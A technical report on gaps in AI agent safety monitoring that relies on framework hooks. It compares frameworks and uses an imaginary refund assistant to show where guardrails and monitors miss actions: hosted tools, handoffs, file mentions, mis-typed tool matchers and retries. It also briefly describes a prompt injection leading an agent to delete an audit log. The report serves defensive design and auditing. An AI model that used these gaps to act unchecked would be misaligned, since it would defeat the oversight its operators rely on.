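# Gaps in AI agent monitoring that relies on framework hooks

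## Agents, hooks and the requirement to check every action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a shell, a database or an e-mail account, so that it can act as well as write. The agent framework is the software that connects the model to its tools and carries out its tool calls. Most frameworks provide hooks, which are named points in a run where developers can attach their own code. Many of the monitors, filters and policy checks that companies put on their agents run at these hooks. In this report, a safety layer is any such monitor, filter or check.

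A safety layer on a hook receives only what the framework passes to it. If the framework calls no hook for an action, or calls one too late, the safety layer cannot stop the action and may have no record of it. A coverage gap is a class of events that the safety layer never receives or receives too late to stop.

### The agent loop

The model itself only produces output tokens, which is to say text. The framework turns that text into actions by running a loop, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

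1. The framework assembles a prompt. It contains instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of tools, with the arguments that each tool takes.
2. The framework sends the prompt to the model. This is the model call.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a proposed tool call, which is a short piece of structured text with a tool's name and its arguments.
4. The framework executes the tool call.
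5. The framework appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model proposes calling the `shell` tool with the command `cat README.md`, Codex runs the command, and the file's text goes into the next prompt, marked with the identifier of the tool call that produced it. The new prompt begins with the old one. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same cycle for its Copilot command-line agent, where each pass makes exactly one model call that includes the full history.

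An agent may need several model calls to finish a small task. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fix failing tests. After the first model call, the agent runs the tests and finds three failures. After the second it reads two files, and after the third it edits the code and reruns the tests. The fourth call produces a closing message. The agent has then made five tool calls in response to one instruction. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds before it answers the user. A person can't comfortably approve that many one at a time, so developers look for a program to do the checking.

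Step 4 covers two kinds of tool. A function tool is the developer's own code. OpenAI's *Functions* explains that the agent requests a call, the code returns a result, and the run continues. A hosted tool belongs to the model provider. OpenAI's *ツール*, the Japanese tools page for its Agents SDK (the company's agent framework), says hosted tools run on OpenAI's servers alongside the model. The model gets both kinds in one list. In Codex, for example, the local shell is listed alongside a web search supplied by OpenAI's API.

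### Hooks, callbacks and middleware

A hook is code that a developer gives to a framework, which calls it when the agent's loop reaches a certain point. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the developer's code calls a library. The simplest hook is a callback, a single function registered for a single event. Anthropic defines its hooks as callbacks that fire at points such as before a tool runs, after it returns, and when the agent finishes.

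Middleware is a component, usually containing several hooks, that a developer places around the steps of the loop. The *Middleware overview* for LangChain, a widely used open-source framework, describes hooks before and after both the model call and tool execution. Developers can stack these components. In LangChain, the first one listed wraps all the others, so their order affects what each one receives.

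For safety, the important difference is between observing hooks, which can only record an event, and blocking hooks, which run before an action and can refuse it. OpenAI's *Lifecycle* lists observing methods that the Agents SDK calls just before and just after each model call. They receive the prompt or the response and return nothing, so they cannot signal a refusal through a return value. In the same SDK, a developer can block calls to a function tool by attaching an input guardrail, which can let the call continue, skip the tool and return a message in its place, or raise an error at once. Anthropic's pre-tool-call hook works similarly. If it rejects the call, the tool does not run and the model receives the rejection as though it were the tool's result. The model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

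A hook's name does not always show whether it can block an action. LangChain's *Custom middleware* separates "node-style" hooks, which run at a fixed point and which it recommends for logging and validation, from "wrap-style" hooks, which receive the pending call and may run it once, several times or not at all, which blocks it. But a node-style hook can also end a run early, as LangChain's own example does once a conversation reaches fifty messages. Anyone assessing a safety layer therefore has to check what the hook can do when it runs and what has already happened by then. OpenAI's output guardrails run after the tool and can replace its result with a rejection message. This keeps the original result from the model, but it cannot undo an action the tool has already taken, such as sending an e-mail.

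Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) base their case for blocking in *AEGIS* on this difference in timing. In their example, an agent is asked to summarise customer feedback. One piece of feedback contains a prompt injection, which is text planted so that the model will treat it as an instruction, and the model proposes a database command that would delete an audit log. A product that only records events will show the command accurately, but only after the agent has attempted it.

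### Why safety layers attach to hooks

Hooks are attractive mostly because they are easy to add to existing agents. Aegis, the system that Yuan and colleagues built, needs two lines of code, one to import it and one to make it patch every supported client library it finds. It covers 14 frameworks this way and leaves the agent's existing code unchanged. Aegis replaces functions inside the client libraries instead of using a hook that their makers offer, but it runs at the same point in the agent's loop and depends on the same path. AWS makes a similar promise in *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, which adds three checkpoints through hooks without changes to the tools or the agent's logic. A company with dozens of agents already running may choose hooks for this reason alone.

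Hooks also provide information in a form that a policy can use. A refund appears at the hook as a tool name, an order number and an amount, while at the network level it may appear as an encrypted connection to a payment company. At the hook, Aegis extracts all the text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks, applies the customer's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

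Yuan and colleagues found that Aegis adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is small next to the one to thirty seconds a typical model call takes. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a suite they had assembled themselves, and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls. These results measure how well the checks judge the calls that reach them, but not how many of an agent's actions do reach them. The paper's threat model states that Aegis does not defend against tool or network calls that start outside the client library it has patched.

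### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Computer security has had a standard for this kind of component since the 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, although some of them could write and run their own programs and one of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's answer, which centered on a reference monitor. The monitor checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user or program may do.

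Anderson sets three requirements for a mechanism that puts the idea into practice. It must be tamper proof, it "must always be invoked", and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements. He adds a condition that bears directly on agents, which is that if a system suspends the check for a group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper proof and small enough to verify.

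He applies the condition to a commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. The operating system was itself a poor candidate for the reference monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had already broken into it several times.

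Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the requirement that no access go unchecked the name it still has, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." According to the paper, the rule applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal operation, and it requires a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. Designers should also be suspicious of any system that remembers an earlier approval to save time, because the authority may have changed since. For an agent, the corresponding questions are whether the checks cover jobs that run outside the conversation, which of several agents made a call, and whether an approval the user gave an hour ago is still valid.

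Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, explains why coverage gaps can go unnoticed for long. Saltzer and Schroeder want a system to refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system shows up quickly because somebody cannot do their work. If a system instead permits everything that no rule forbids, a mistake tends to let something through, and normal use may never reveal it. A tool call that goes through no hook fails this way, since the tool still runs and the task succeeds, giving nobody a reason to complain.

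The two authors also discuss using records as a substitute for prevention, and an observing hook provides roughly that. They compare the approach to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the damage will show. They found it rare in computer systems because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the record.

### A guarantee that the framework's maintainers control

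A safety layer built on hooks can meet part of this standard through its own design. Its code can be short, and it can block anything its policy does not recognise. But it cannot ensure that it is always invoked, because the framework's maintainers choose where the agent loop calls outside code, which kinds of tool each of those points applies to and what data the hook receives. LangChain says that middleware "is not a separate runtime", and its hooks run inside the program that the framework builds for the agent.

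The maintainers can also change their choices in any release. Strands Agents, the framework AWS uses above, called the event before a tool runs `BeforeToolInvocationEvent` in version 0.3, and its current documentation calls it `BeforeToolCallEvent`. If the old name produces an error, a developer will find the problem in minutes. But a release that added a new kind of tool and left it outside the existing event would produce no error. Anderson had a related worry about operating systems, that customers had no way to certify that a manufacturer's update contained no hidden entrance. He was concerned about sabotage, but in agent frameworks ordinary product development is enough to create a gap in monitoring.

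His condition about suspended checks applies here too. If the safety layer works only when the framework calls it, the framework is part of the security apparatus, and someone would have to protect and verify all of it, as with GCOS III. Tampering is another problem. Anthropic's hooks run in the developer's application process, outside the model's context, so text in a prompt cannot simply overwrite them. But a function tool's code may run in that same process, in which case a compromised tool would run alongside the check that should restrain it.

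Hooks are a convenient add-on and can be useful without meeting a military standard from 1972. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves say that their principles are not absolute rules and serve best as warnings. A layer that catches most accidental mistakes is worth having, because even an agent with no ill intent makes plenty of them. But an agent that obeys a planted instruction is fairly close to the hostile program that worried Anderson, which is why Yuan and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted component. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that developers should deliberately apply the 1975 principles to agents. Its proposed design sends every exchange between an agent and an outside service through a firewall, and checks every request for personal data, including repeated requests. Even developers who do not expect to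 meet the standard can use it to replace a vague question about safety with one they can answer, namely which actions can happen without a check.

### The refund assistant

A single imaginary case makes that question concrete. An online shop runs an assistant that handles refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. In dealing with the request, the assistant's software takes seven actions:

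1. The main agent looks up the order with a function tool.
2. It runs a hosted web search to see whether the kettle's maker has announced a recall.
3. A background job writes a note about the complaint to long-term memory, the store from which the assistant draws in later conversations.
4. The main agent starts a subagent, a second agent with its own context, to handle the correspondence.
5. The subagent sends an e-mail.
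6. The main agent calls the refund tool, which pays the customer.
7. The refund tool's code sends the text of the order directly to a second model provider, whose model rates the risk of fraud.

The payment, the e-mail and the stored note are effects, meaning changes outside the model. The order lookup changes nothing, but complete mediation also covers it because it gives the agent access to a customer's data. The web search and the fraud rating both send text to another company's servers.

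The shop has one safety layer, which wraps only the main agent's function tools. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard* documents a commercial product that attaches to function tools in much the same way. Before a wrapped tool runs, the shop's layer reads the tool's name and arguments, then allows the call, refuses it or holds it for an employee. The layer's two rules are that an employee must approve any refund above 100 dollars and that order details may go only to the customer.

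## How agent frameworks expose hooks

A framework can call a hook as a function inside the agent's own process, or it can start a separate program and wait for a response. LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Strands Agents call functions. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code mostly start separate programs. The designs differ in what data a hook receives, what responses it can return and who in a company can install it.

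### Functions that wrap a step

LangChain middleware can define six hooks. `before_agent` and `after_agent` run once per request, while `before_model` and `after_model` run before and after each model call. `wrap_model_call` runs around each model call, and `wrap_tool_call` runs around each tool call.

LangChain passes the before and after hooks the agent's state, which holds the conversation so far and any fields the developer has added, such as a customer's identity. These hooks return changes to the state, or nothing. They can also return a jump to the model, the tools or the end of the run. A safety layer can use `after_model` to block a tool call by jumping to the end of the run, because this hook runs after the model proposes the call and before LangChain executes it.

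A wrapping hook receives the pending request and a handler, the function that carries out the request. The hook can block the request by not calling the handler. Developers register a list of middleware for each agent, and the order of the list matters.

Suppose the broken kettle cost 140 dollars, and the shop builds its assistant on LangChain with three middleware components: a log, the rule about refunds above 100 dollars, and a component that retries failed calls, in that order. If each component defines all six hooks, the refund goes through them like this:

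1. LangChain runs the `before_agent` hooks in list order (log, rule, retry), then the `before_model` hooks in the same order.
2. The `wrap_model_call` hooks nest. The log's hook calls the rule's hook, which calls the retry component's hook, which calls the model. The model proposes a refund of 140 dollars.
3. The `after_model` hooks run in reverse, so the retry component receives the model's response first and the log receives it last.
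4. The `wrap_tool_call` hooks nest in the same way as in step 2. The log records the proposed refund and hands it to the rule. The rule reads the amount and returns a message saying that an employee must approve it. Because the rule never calls its handler, neither the retry component nor the refund tool runs.
5. The message travels back out through the log and reaches the model in place of a result. When the agent finishes, LangChain runs the `after_agent` hooks in reverse order.

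Now suppose the kettle cost 80 dollars. The rule calls its handler once, but the retry component sits between the rule and the tool and may call the tool several times. If the payment company pays the customer and its reply gets lost, a retry could pay the customer again after only one check. Moving the rule to the end of the list, next to the tool, would make it run before every attempt, but it would also have to keep a record of the earlier attempt to block the new one.

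LangChain generally advises developers to put critical middleware first in the list, which makes it the outermost component. This works well for a log, because the outermost component receives every call, including those that an inner component refuses, but it works less well for a check, because inner components can change a request after the check has read it. For example, LangChain shows a component that adds text to the system message, the developer's standing instructions to the model, before passing the request on. A filter wrapped around that component would approve the prompt before the text was added.

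A safety layer that keeps its audit record in the agent's state can lose entries in two ways. A wrapping hook can return changes to the agent's state along with a model response. If an outer component then retries the model call, LangChain discards the changes from the abandoned attempt. If two components set the same ordinary field, the outer one's value replaces the inner one's. Writing to a separate log avoids both problems.

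### Events and typed decisions

In Strands Agents, a developer instead registers a callback for a type of event, and the framework calls it with an object describing that event. The object for a tool call contains the selected tool, the arguments and the "invocation state", which is data the application supplies for the run, such as a user's identifier. The callback acts by changing the object. In the Python version, it can substitute another tool or cancel the call by filling in a field named `cancel_tool`. The TypeScript version also has an event that fires before a batch of tool calls, where a callback can cancel them all. This would suit a rule about combinations of calls, such as reading a customer's file and posting something to the web in the same step.

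In Strands Agents, callbacks for "before" events run in the order they were registered and those for "after" events run in reverse, much as in LangChain. A developer can override this by giving a callback a number, where lower numbers run earlier. The framework's own hooks use numbers between -100 and 100, but developers can use any number, including infinity for a callback that must run last. If two callbacks are set to infinity, their order depends on when they were registered, so anyone who needs a check to run last still has to know what else is installed.

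Letting every callback change a shared object has a cost, which Strands Agents' *Interventions* describes. When two plugins change the same property, the later change wins and nobody gets a warning. The framework also has no way to tell a firm refusal from a suggestion that the model try something else, because both appear as a cancelled call. Interventions are a layer on top of hooks that addresses this. An intervention handler leaves the object alone and returns one of five decisions:

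- Proceed lets the operation continue.
- Deny blocks it and skips the handlers that have not yet run.
- Guide cancels it and gives the model feedback for another attempt.
- Confirm pauses the run for approval.
- Transform changes the content before the operation continues.

The framework runs handlers in the order they were registered and combines their results by fixed rules. If several handlers return Guide, the model receives all their feedback in one message. A denial overrides any other result and skips the remaining handlers, so a logging handler registered after an authorization check would not record the calls that the check denied.

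Which decisions take effect depends on when the handler runs. A handler can deny a whole request, a model call or a tool call before it starts. Returning Deny after a tool has run only produces a warning. Confirm works only before a tool call. After a model response, a handler can return Guide to make the model answer again, but Strands Agents sets no limit on these retries, so the handler has to count them and eventually stop.

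Anyone assessing a system also needs to look closely at "confirm", because its presence in the code doesn't prove that a person was asked. A developer can supply the response in advance, in which case the run never pauses. One of the examples approves every search this way.

Developers register interventions per agent. Each intervention registers an ordinary hook callback, so it can act only where the framework already has an event. Interventions make refusals more reliable but do not extend the safety layer's coverage.

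Strands Agents also has orchestrators, which run several agents as the nodes of a graph or as a group, and a developer can attach callbacks to the orchestrator. Their coverage depends on the programming language. In TypeScript, a callback can cancel a node before its agent starts. In the equivalent Python example, the callback detects the node, but according to the example, skipping it would need more code specific to the orchestrator. The Rust version has no orchestration events. A safety layer that a company has assessed in TypeScript may therefore not work with the same design if another team rewrites the agent in Rust.

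### Guardrails on an agent or a tool

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, developers attach each check to the component it concerns. An input guardrail is attached to an agent and checks the user's request. The SDK calls the guardrail with the input and the run's context, and the guardrail returns some information and a true-or-false value called a tripwire. If the tripwire is true, the SDK raises an error that the application has to catch. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer support agent that should not do homework. Its guardrail runs a second agent that only judges whether the user wants help with mathematics homework, and trips if so.

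An output guardrail checks the agent's final answer. Neither input nor output guardrails receive the individual tool calls in between. The SDK provides guardrails on function tools for those calls.

A developer can mark a tool as needing approval if a person should decide whether it runs. When the model calls a marked tool, the SDK records an interruption instead of running the tool, then returns the pending calls to the application with a saved copy of the run's state. The application approves or rejects each call and resumes the same run. It can store the state in the meantime, so an employee at the shop could approve a refund the next morning. OpenAI says the pause also works for tools that belong to another agent later in the run.

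The SDK guarantees the pause but leaves the decision to the application's code. OpenAI's short example, which cancels a customer's order, loops through the pending calls and approves each one. The example only demonstrates the interface, but if a developer copied it unchanged, the application would approve every pending call automatically.

Where a guardrail is attached also limits when it runs. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If one agent manages others, OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. The shop could log each model call with the SDK's lifecycle events, the observing hooks introduced above, but it would need a guardrail or an approval to refuse anything.

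### Programs outside the agent's process

Claude Code and Codex usually run a hook as a separate program. When an event occurs, the framework starts the program, sends it a description of the event as JSON (a text format for structured data), and reads its output. The program can be written in any language and needs no access to the agent's code. This suits coding agents, which people install as finished products.

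Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists five kinds of handler for Claude Code. A hook can run a shell command, send the event to a web address, call a tool on a server, prompt a Claude model, or start a subagent that investigates before it decides. The web option lets a company keep its policy on a central server instead of on each developer's machine. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex ran only command handlers in May 2026, and skipped prompt and agent handlers even though its configuration accepted them.

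Suppose the shop runs its assistant on Claude Code and keeps the refund tool on a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. If the server is called `shop`, the tool's name in Claude Code is `mcp__shop__refund`. The shop registers a script for `PreToolUse`, the event before a tool call, and adds a matcher, a pattern that selects tools by name. The pattern `mcp__shop__.*` selects every tool on the server. The shorter `mcp__shop` selects none of them, because Claude Code compares a pattern made only of plain characters with the tool's full name, and no tool has that exact name. With the shorter pattern, the script would never run and the refunds would go through without it.

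When the model proposes the 140-dollar refund, the script receives the session ID, working directory, permission mode, tool name, arguments and call ID. If a subagent made the call, the script also receives the subagent's identity, which helps with Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that a check identify the source of a request. For an MCP tool, it also receives the server's name and where its definition came from. Anthropic advises developers to base trust on the definition's origin, not on the name.

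When the script finds an amount above 100 dollars, it can respond in several ways. To block the call, it can print `deny` with a reason, which the model receives, or exit with code 2, which Claude Code treats as a refusal. It can print `ask` to have the user decide, or `allow` to skip that prompt in most cases. If it exits normally and prints nothing, Claude Code applies its usual permission rules. Those rules still apply after an `allow`, so a hook cannot approve a call that a company's rules forbid.

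Claude Code has a fourth decision, `defer`, for cases like a customer service assistant, where nobody is at the keyboard. The turn ends without a refund, and the pending call stays on disk, for 30 days by default. The shop's own software collects an employee's answer and resumes the session. Claude Code then fires `PreToolUse` again for the same call, and this time the script can return `allow` or `deny`. This works only if the session is running non-interactively and the model proposed only one tool call in that turn. Otherwise, Claude Code ignores the `defer` with a warning and applies its normal permission rules, so a shop that relied on `defer` would want those rules to refuse large refunds by themselves.

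After a tool issues a refund, the `PostToolUse` event passes the tool's result to a script. The script can replace what the model reads, for instance to remove a card number, but it runs too late to prevent the refund.

### Several scripts and rewritten calls

A `PreToolUse` script can also change a call by returning new arguments. These replace all the original arguments, so a script that lowers a refund to 100 dollars must also copy the order number, or the tool will run without one.

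Claude Code starts all the matching scripts at the same time, so they do not nest as LangChain's middleware does. If their decisions differ, a denial takes precedence, followed by `defer`, `ask` and `allow`. Developers therefore don't have to decide which check should be outermost, but a script is not guaranteed to receive another script's changes. Claude Code reduces this risk by applying its permission rules to the rewritten arguments instead of the model's original ones.

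In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that judges actions) reviews tool calls so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. If a hook changes the arguments after that review without returning a decision, Claude Code can refuse the changed call. The agent may then propose the changed call itself, and the classifier reviews it. If the agent's proposal matches the changed call exactly, the hook runs again and can still refuse it, but Claude Code discards any new changes the hook makes, so the tool runs with the arguments the classifier reviewed. Anthropic exempts some changes to shell commands and file edits. For other tools, this is a practical solution to the problem with LangChain's list order, which lets one component alter a request that another has already approved.

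Codex uses many of Claude Code's event names and a similar format, and it sets some of the same environment variables so that existing plugins work. *Codex CLI Hooks After GA* (Vaughan, 2026) counts ten events in version 0.133, compared with more than thirty in Anthropic's reference. The answers a script can return also differ. In May 2026 a Codex script could deny a tool call or allow it with new arguments, but OpenAI did not yet support `ask`. Codex reported that answer as an error and continued with the call. A team that moved its refund script from Claude Code to Codex would have lost its approval step, and the script would have needed to return `deny` to stop the call.

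The data company Snowflake has an agent SDK that uses many of the same event names, but it calls functions in the application's process instead of starting separate programs. An assessor can tell from a shared name such as `PreToolUse` when a hook runs, but has to read each product's documentation to learn how it runs and which of its responses have any effect.

### Where a hook applies

A hook's scope determines whether it covers tools and agents added later. A tool guardrail in the Agents SDK protects one tool, so if the shop adds a tool for store credit, that tool has no guardrail until a developer attaches one. LangChain's `wrap_tool_call` and the tool event in Strands Agents belong to the agent, so they would cover the store credit tool as soon as it was added. A second agent would need its own registration. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, a hook with a wider scope is closer to a safe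 default.

Coding agents offer the widest range of hook options. In Claude Code, a hook can apply to one user's projects, a single project, a plugin, a subagent while it runs, or an entire organization. Claude Code merges the hooks from these levels, so a project can add to the organization's hooks but cannot replace them. A user can switch off hooks with one setting, except those an administrator has installed. Administrators can also forbid most other hooks, which prevents a project from adding its own scripts.

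Safety checks set at the narrower levels do not always run. Claude Code sessions in the cloud do not read the personal settings file on a developer's computer, so they skip any check that exists only there. A skill, a packaged set of instructions that an agent can load, may include its own hooks. Since version 2.1.304, the skills from one source can register at most 1,024 hooks in a session, and a skill that exceeds the limit runs without any of its hooks. Few companies will reach that number, but a required check is safer in the organization's settings than in a skill.

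Codex has a similar level for administrators, who can force hooks on and allow only the organization's own hooks. Codex does not deliver the scripts, so the company has to install and update them on every machine by other means. For all other command hooks, Codex requires the user to review and trust the exact definition. It stores a fingerprint of the trusted version, and if the definition changes, it skips the hook until someone reviews it again. This protects users from a malicious script in a downloaded project, but an ordinary edit to a safety check's definition also turns the check off until the user approves the new version. This is another reason for a company to install such checks centrally.

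### Which steps have a hook

Step-by-step comparisons of frameworks require care because one step can have more than one hook. When Claude Code starts a subagent, a `SubagentStart` hook can add text to the subagent's context but cannot prevent it from starting. However, the model normally starts a subagent by calling a tool named `Agent`, and a `PreToolUse` hook can refuse that call. A `PreToolUse` hook can also refuse a memory write that the agent makes through a tool. Anthropic's examples include a hook that logs every operation on a memory server.

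Claude Code has no hook event for the model call itself. However, one hook can block a prompt before it reaches the model, and another can end the loop after a batch of tool calls, before the next model call. These hooks receive the new prompt or the tool results, but not the complete request sent to the model. In LangChain, a hook on the model call receives the complete request and can change it.

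In context compaction, the last row in the table below, a framework replaces a long conversation with a summary to fit the model's limit. A safety layer may need to intervene at this step because the summary can leave out a restriction the user set earlier. Claude Code lets a hook block compaction. Codex has events before and after compaction, and hooks on both can return a field that marks the hook's run as stopped.

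In the table, "no hook" means the framework's list of hooks has no event for the step. "No guardrail" and "no intervention" mean the framework has no guardrail or intervention specific to the step. In every column, a step that happens through a tool call may still trigger the tool hook. The dates are those of the documentation.

| Step | LangChain (12 May 2026) | OpenAI Agents SDK (25 November 2026) | Claude Code 2.1.319 (22 November 2026) | Codex 0.133 (26 May 2026) | Strands Agents (22 September and 3 December 2026) |
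|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Blocking | Observing; blocking for the first agent's input | Blocking, at the prompt and after each batch of tool calls | No hook for individual calls | Blocking |
| Tool call | Blocking | Blocking, for function tools with a guardrail and tools marked for approval | Blocking | Blocking, for supported tools | Blocking |
| Memory write | No hook | No guardrail | No hook | No hook | No intervention |
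| Subagent start | No hook | No guardrail | Can add context but not block; blocking through the `Agent` tool | Can add context but not block | Blocking for orchestrator nodes in TypeScript |
| Context compaction | No hook | No guardrail | Blocking | Hooks before and after, which can return a stop field | No intervention |

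## Tool calls that the tool hook does not see

Most frameworks have more than one way to carry out a tool call. Each kind of tool usually has its own handler, the part of the framework that acts on the model's proposed call, and a tool hook runs only if that handler calls it.

Codex edits files with a tool called `apply_patch`. *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a report from 3 April 2026 that this tool's handler emitted no hook event before or after a patch. A script that guarded certain files would not have run when Codex patched one of them. The maintainers fixed this by adding the missing event code to the handler. MCP tools got their hook events separately, in version 0.124 later that month. The event before a tool call was named `PreToolUse` throughout, so a developer could not tell from the name alone which tools it covered.

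The exclusions that vendors document have three causes. Some calls take another path through the framework, some run on the provider's servers, and some content reaches the model without any tool call. Developers can also make a hook miss calls by giving it the wrong tool name.

### Other paths through the framework

OpenAI's Agents SDK applies tool guardrails in the code path that runs function tools. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, in a version from March 2026, excludes hosted tools and the SDK's built-in computer, shell and patch tools. OpenAI's Japanese version from May also excludes handoffs and agents that a developer has turned into tools with `agent.asTool()`. A handoff transfers the conversation to another agent. The SDK presents it to the model as if it were a function tool but runs it on a separate path. The `agent.asTool()` method has no option for a guardrail. The longer list may reflect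 fuller documentation rather than a change in the software.

The guardrail does not check the built-in tools, even when they run on the developer's own machine. According to OpenAI, computer use and patches run locally, and the shell can run either locally or in a hosted container. A single shell command can delete files or send data elsewhere. As a remedy, OpenAI's November 2026 documentation recommends human approval for edits, shell commands and sensitive MCP actions. A developer who wants an automatic check could instead leave out the general shell and write function tools for the few commands the agent needs, each with its own guardrail. For handoffs and agents used as tools, the developer has to put the guardrails on the function tools of the agent that does the work.

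A safety product built on the framework inherits these exclusions. Arcjet's JavaScript adapter wraps the method that runs a function tool, and its Python adapter adds an input guardrail to the tool. Neither covers hosted tools, MCP, agents used as tools, or the computer and shell tools. Arcjet says in a separate comparison, based on OpenAI's documentation as of 25 September 2026, that its check before a run also does not cover hosted tools or handoffs. A company buying such a product should ask where it attaches to the framework, because this determines most of what it can miss.

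As of 26 May 2026, the date of OpenAI's newest available documentation for Codex hooks, `PreToolUse` covered patches, MCP tools and simple shell calls. It intercepted only some calls made through `unified_exec`, a newer mechanism that exchanges input and output with a shell command while it runs. It also did not cover web search or any other tool that was neither a shell nor an MCP tool. OpenAI described the hook as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work with another tool. For example, the agent can change a file with a patch or with a shell command, so a rule that checks only patches does not protect the file.

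A developer who publishes as serpro69 ran into these limits in May 2026 when supporting both Claude Code and Codex with one set of security policies. One policy listed files that the agent must not read. A hook could enforce it on Claude Code, but Codex hooks could not intercept the `read_file` tool or web search. serpro69 recorded the gap and accepted it.

Codex has changed since then. Versions 0.150 and 0.151, released on 26 and 29 August 2026, let hooks intercept MCP results and user interruptions. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.150.0 & v0.151.0*, writes that these releases close the last gaps in the hook architecture. But he is counting the phases of a turn, from the first prompt to an interruption. Even when a framework has a hook for every phase, some tools can still skip the hook for tool calls. By late November, OpenAI's documentation linked to version 0.167. To find calls that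 skip the hook in its installed version, a team can register a hook that records every call, have the agent use each of its tools once, and look for calls that appear in the session's transcript but not in the record.

Claude Code's tool hook has much wider coverage. According to Anthropic's November 2026 reference, it can match every tool except `EndConversation`, which skips the hooks both before and after a call. Claude Code also has a `FileChanged` event, which runs when a watched file changes on disk, whatever changed it. This covers a file that a shell command has overwritten, but the event runs after the change and cannot prevent it.

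### Tools on the provider's servers

A hosted tool runs during the model call. The framework sends a request, and the model proposes a search. The provider's server runs the search and adds the results to the model's context. The model may then search again or write its answer, and the framework receives the response only when the model has finished. A hook in the framework cannot run between the proposal and the search, because the framework is still waiting. A blocking hook around the model call can refuse the whole request, but at that point nobody knows whether the model will search or what it will search for.

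OpenAI's hosted tools are web search, file search, a code interpreter, image generation and tool search. Most of these retrieve or produce information. Hosted MCP goes further because an MCP server can also take actions, such as changing a record in another company's system. According to OpenAI's December 2026 guide, the developer puts the server's address in the request. OpenAI's API then fetches the server's list of tools, calls the tools that the model chooses, and puts their output into the model's context. It may make several calls within one request. The response lists each call with its arguments and result, which is a good record but arrives too late for a check to block anything.

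By default, the API asks for approval before it shares any data with a remote server. It returns the tool's name and the proposed arguments, and makes the call only after the developer's application sends a new request approving it. Each approval covers one call. Before approving a call, the application can apply a policy, as it would in a blocking hook. Developers can also use the `allowed_tools` setting to limit which of the server's tools the model can use. OpenAI recommends that they review all data sent to a remote server and consider logging it.

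Developers can use the `require_approval` setting to turn off approvals for some tools or for the whole server. OpenAI's first example does this for a read-only public documentation server, where little could go wrong. But an example that connects to a user's Google Calendar also sets approval to `never`. A developer who copied this setting for a tool that makes changes would remove the only point where their own code could refuse a call.

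Hooks can intercept web searches when the framework treats them as ordinary tool calls, as Claude Code does. Its `PreToolUse` hook receives the query, along with any lists of allowed and blocked domains, and can block the search.

Hooks can also have the opposite gap. Google's *Hooks*, in a November 2026 copy, describes an agent that runs in an isolated sandbox on Google's servers. The hooks run there too, and cover code execution and the built-in tools that view, write, edit, list and delete files. They do not cover the developer's own functions or external MCP tools, because the system handles those calls outside the sandbox. A developer who moved from the Agents SDK to Google's agent and attached a check to its hooks would gain coverage of the shell but lose coverage of their own functions. Those functions would need a check in the code that runs them.

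Whether a hook runs can also depend on where a company stores the agent's definition. GitHub's Copilot lets developers include hooks in the file that defines an agent, but as of June 2026, GitHub did not run those hooks if the definition was remote or hosted by an organization. A company might well move its definitions to a central location to control them better, which would disable the checks inside them. It would then need to install those checks elsewhere, such as in the repository's own hooks.

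### Content that arrives without a tool call

Suppose a company registers a `PreToolUse` hook on Claude Code's `Read` tool to keep a file of customer addresses away from the model. If the model tries to open the file with `Read`, the hook blocks the call. But if a user types `@` and the file's name in a prompt, Claude Code inserts the file's contents while it builds the prompt. The model has not called a tool, so no `PreToolUse` hook runs.

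The user causes this, so the main risk is an accidental disclosure and not a hijacked agent. It still defeats a rule that certain data must never reach the model. Anthropic documents two remedies:

- A deny rule for `Read` in Claude Code's permission settings blocks the paths it names, including when a user mentions them with `@`.
- Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FILE_MENTIONS=1` stops Claude Code from inserting any mentioned file. The model receives the path and a note to read the file with its tools, and if it does so, the hook runs.

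The setting requires version 2.1.299 or later, and Claude Code ignores it in a project's own settings. A company that wants it to apply to everyone should put it in the settings that administrators manage.

Skills, the packaged instructions mentioned earlier, can also be loaded in two ways. The model can call the `Skill` tool, which triggers `PreToolUse`, or a user can type a slash and the skill's name, which doesn't trigger it. Claude Code has a separate event for typed skills, `UserPromptExpansion`, and a hook on that event can block the skill. A company that wants to restrict a deployment skill, for example, needs a hook on each event.

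A filter on submitted prompts does not fully replace the second hook. When a user types `/deploy staging`, the `UserPromptSubmit` hook receives only those words, not the skill's instructions, so it can block the command by name but cannot search the instructions for forbidden content. Skills can also contain shell commands whose output Claude Code adds to the prompt. If the hook blocks the prompt, those commands do not run.

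### Hooks that match the wrong name
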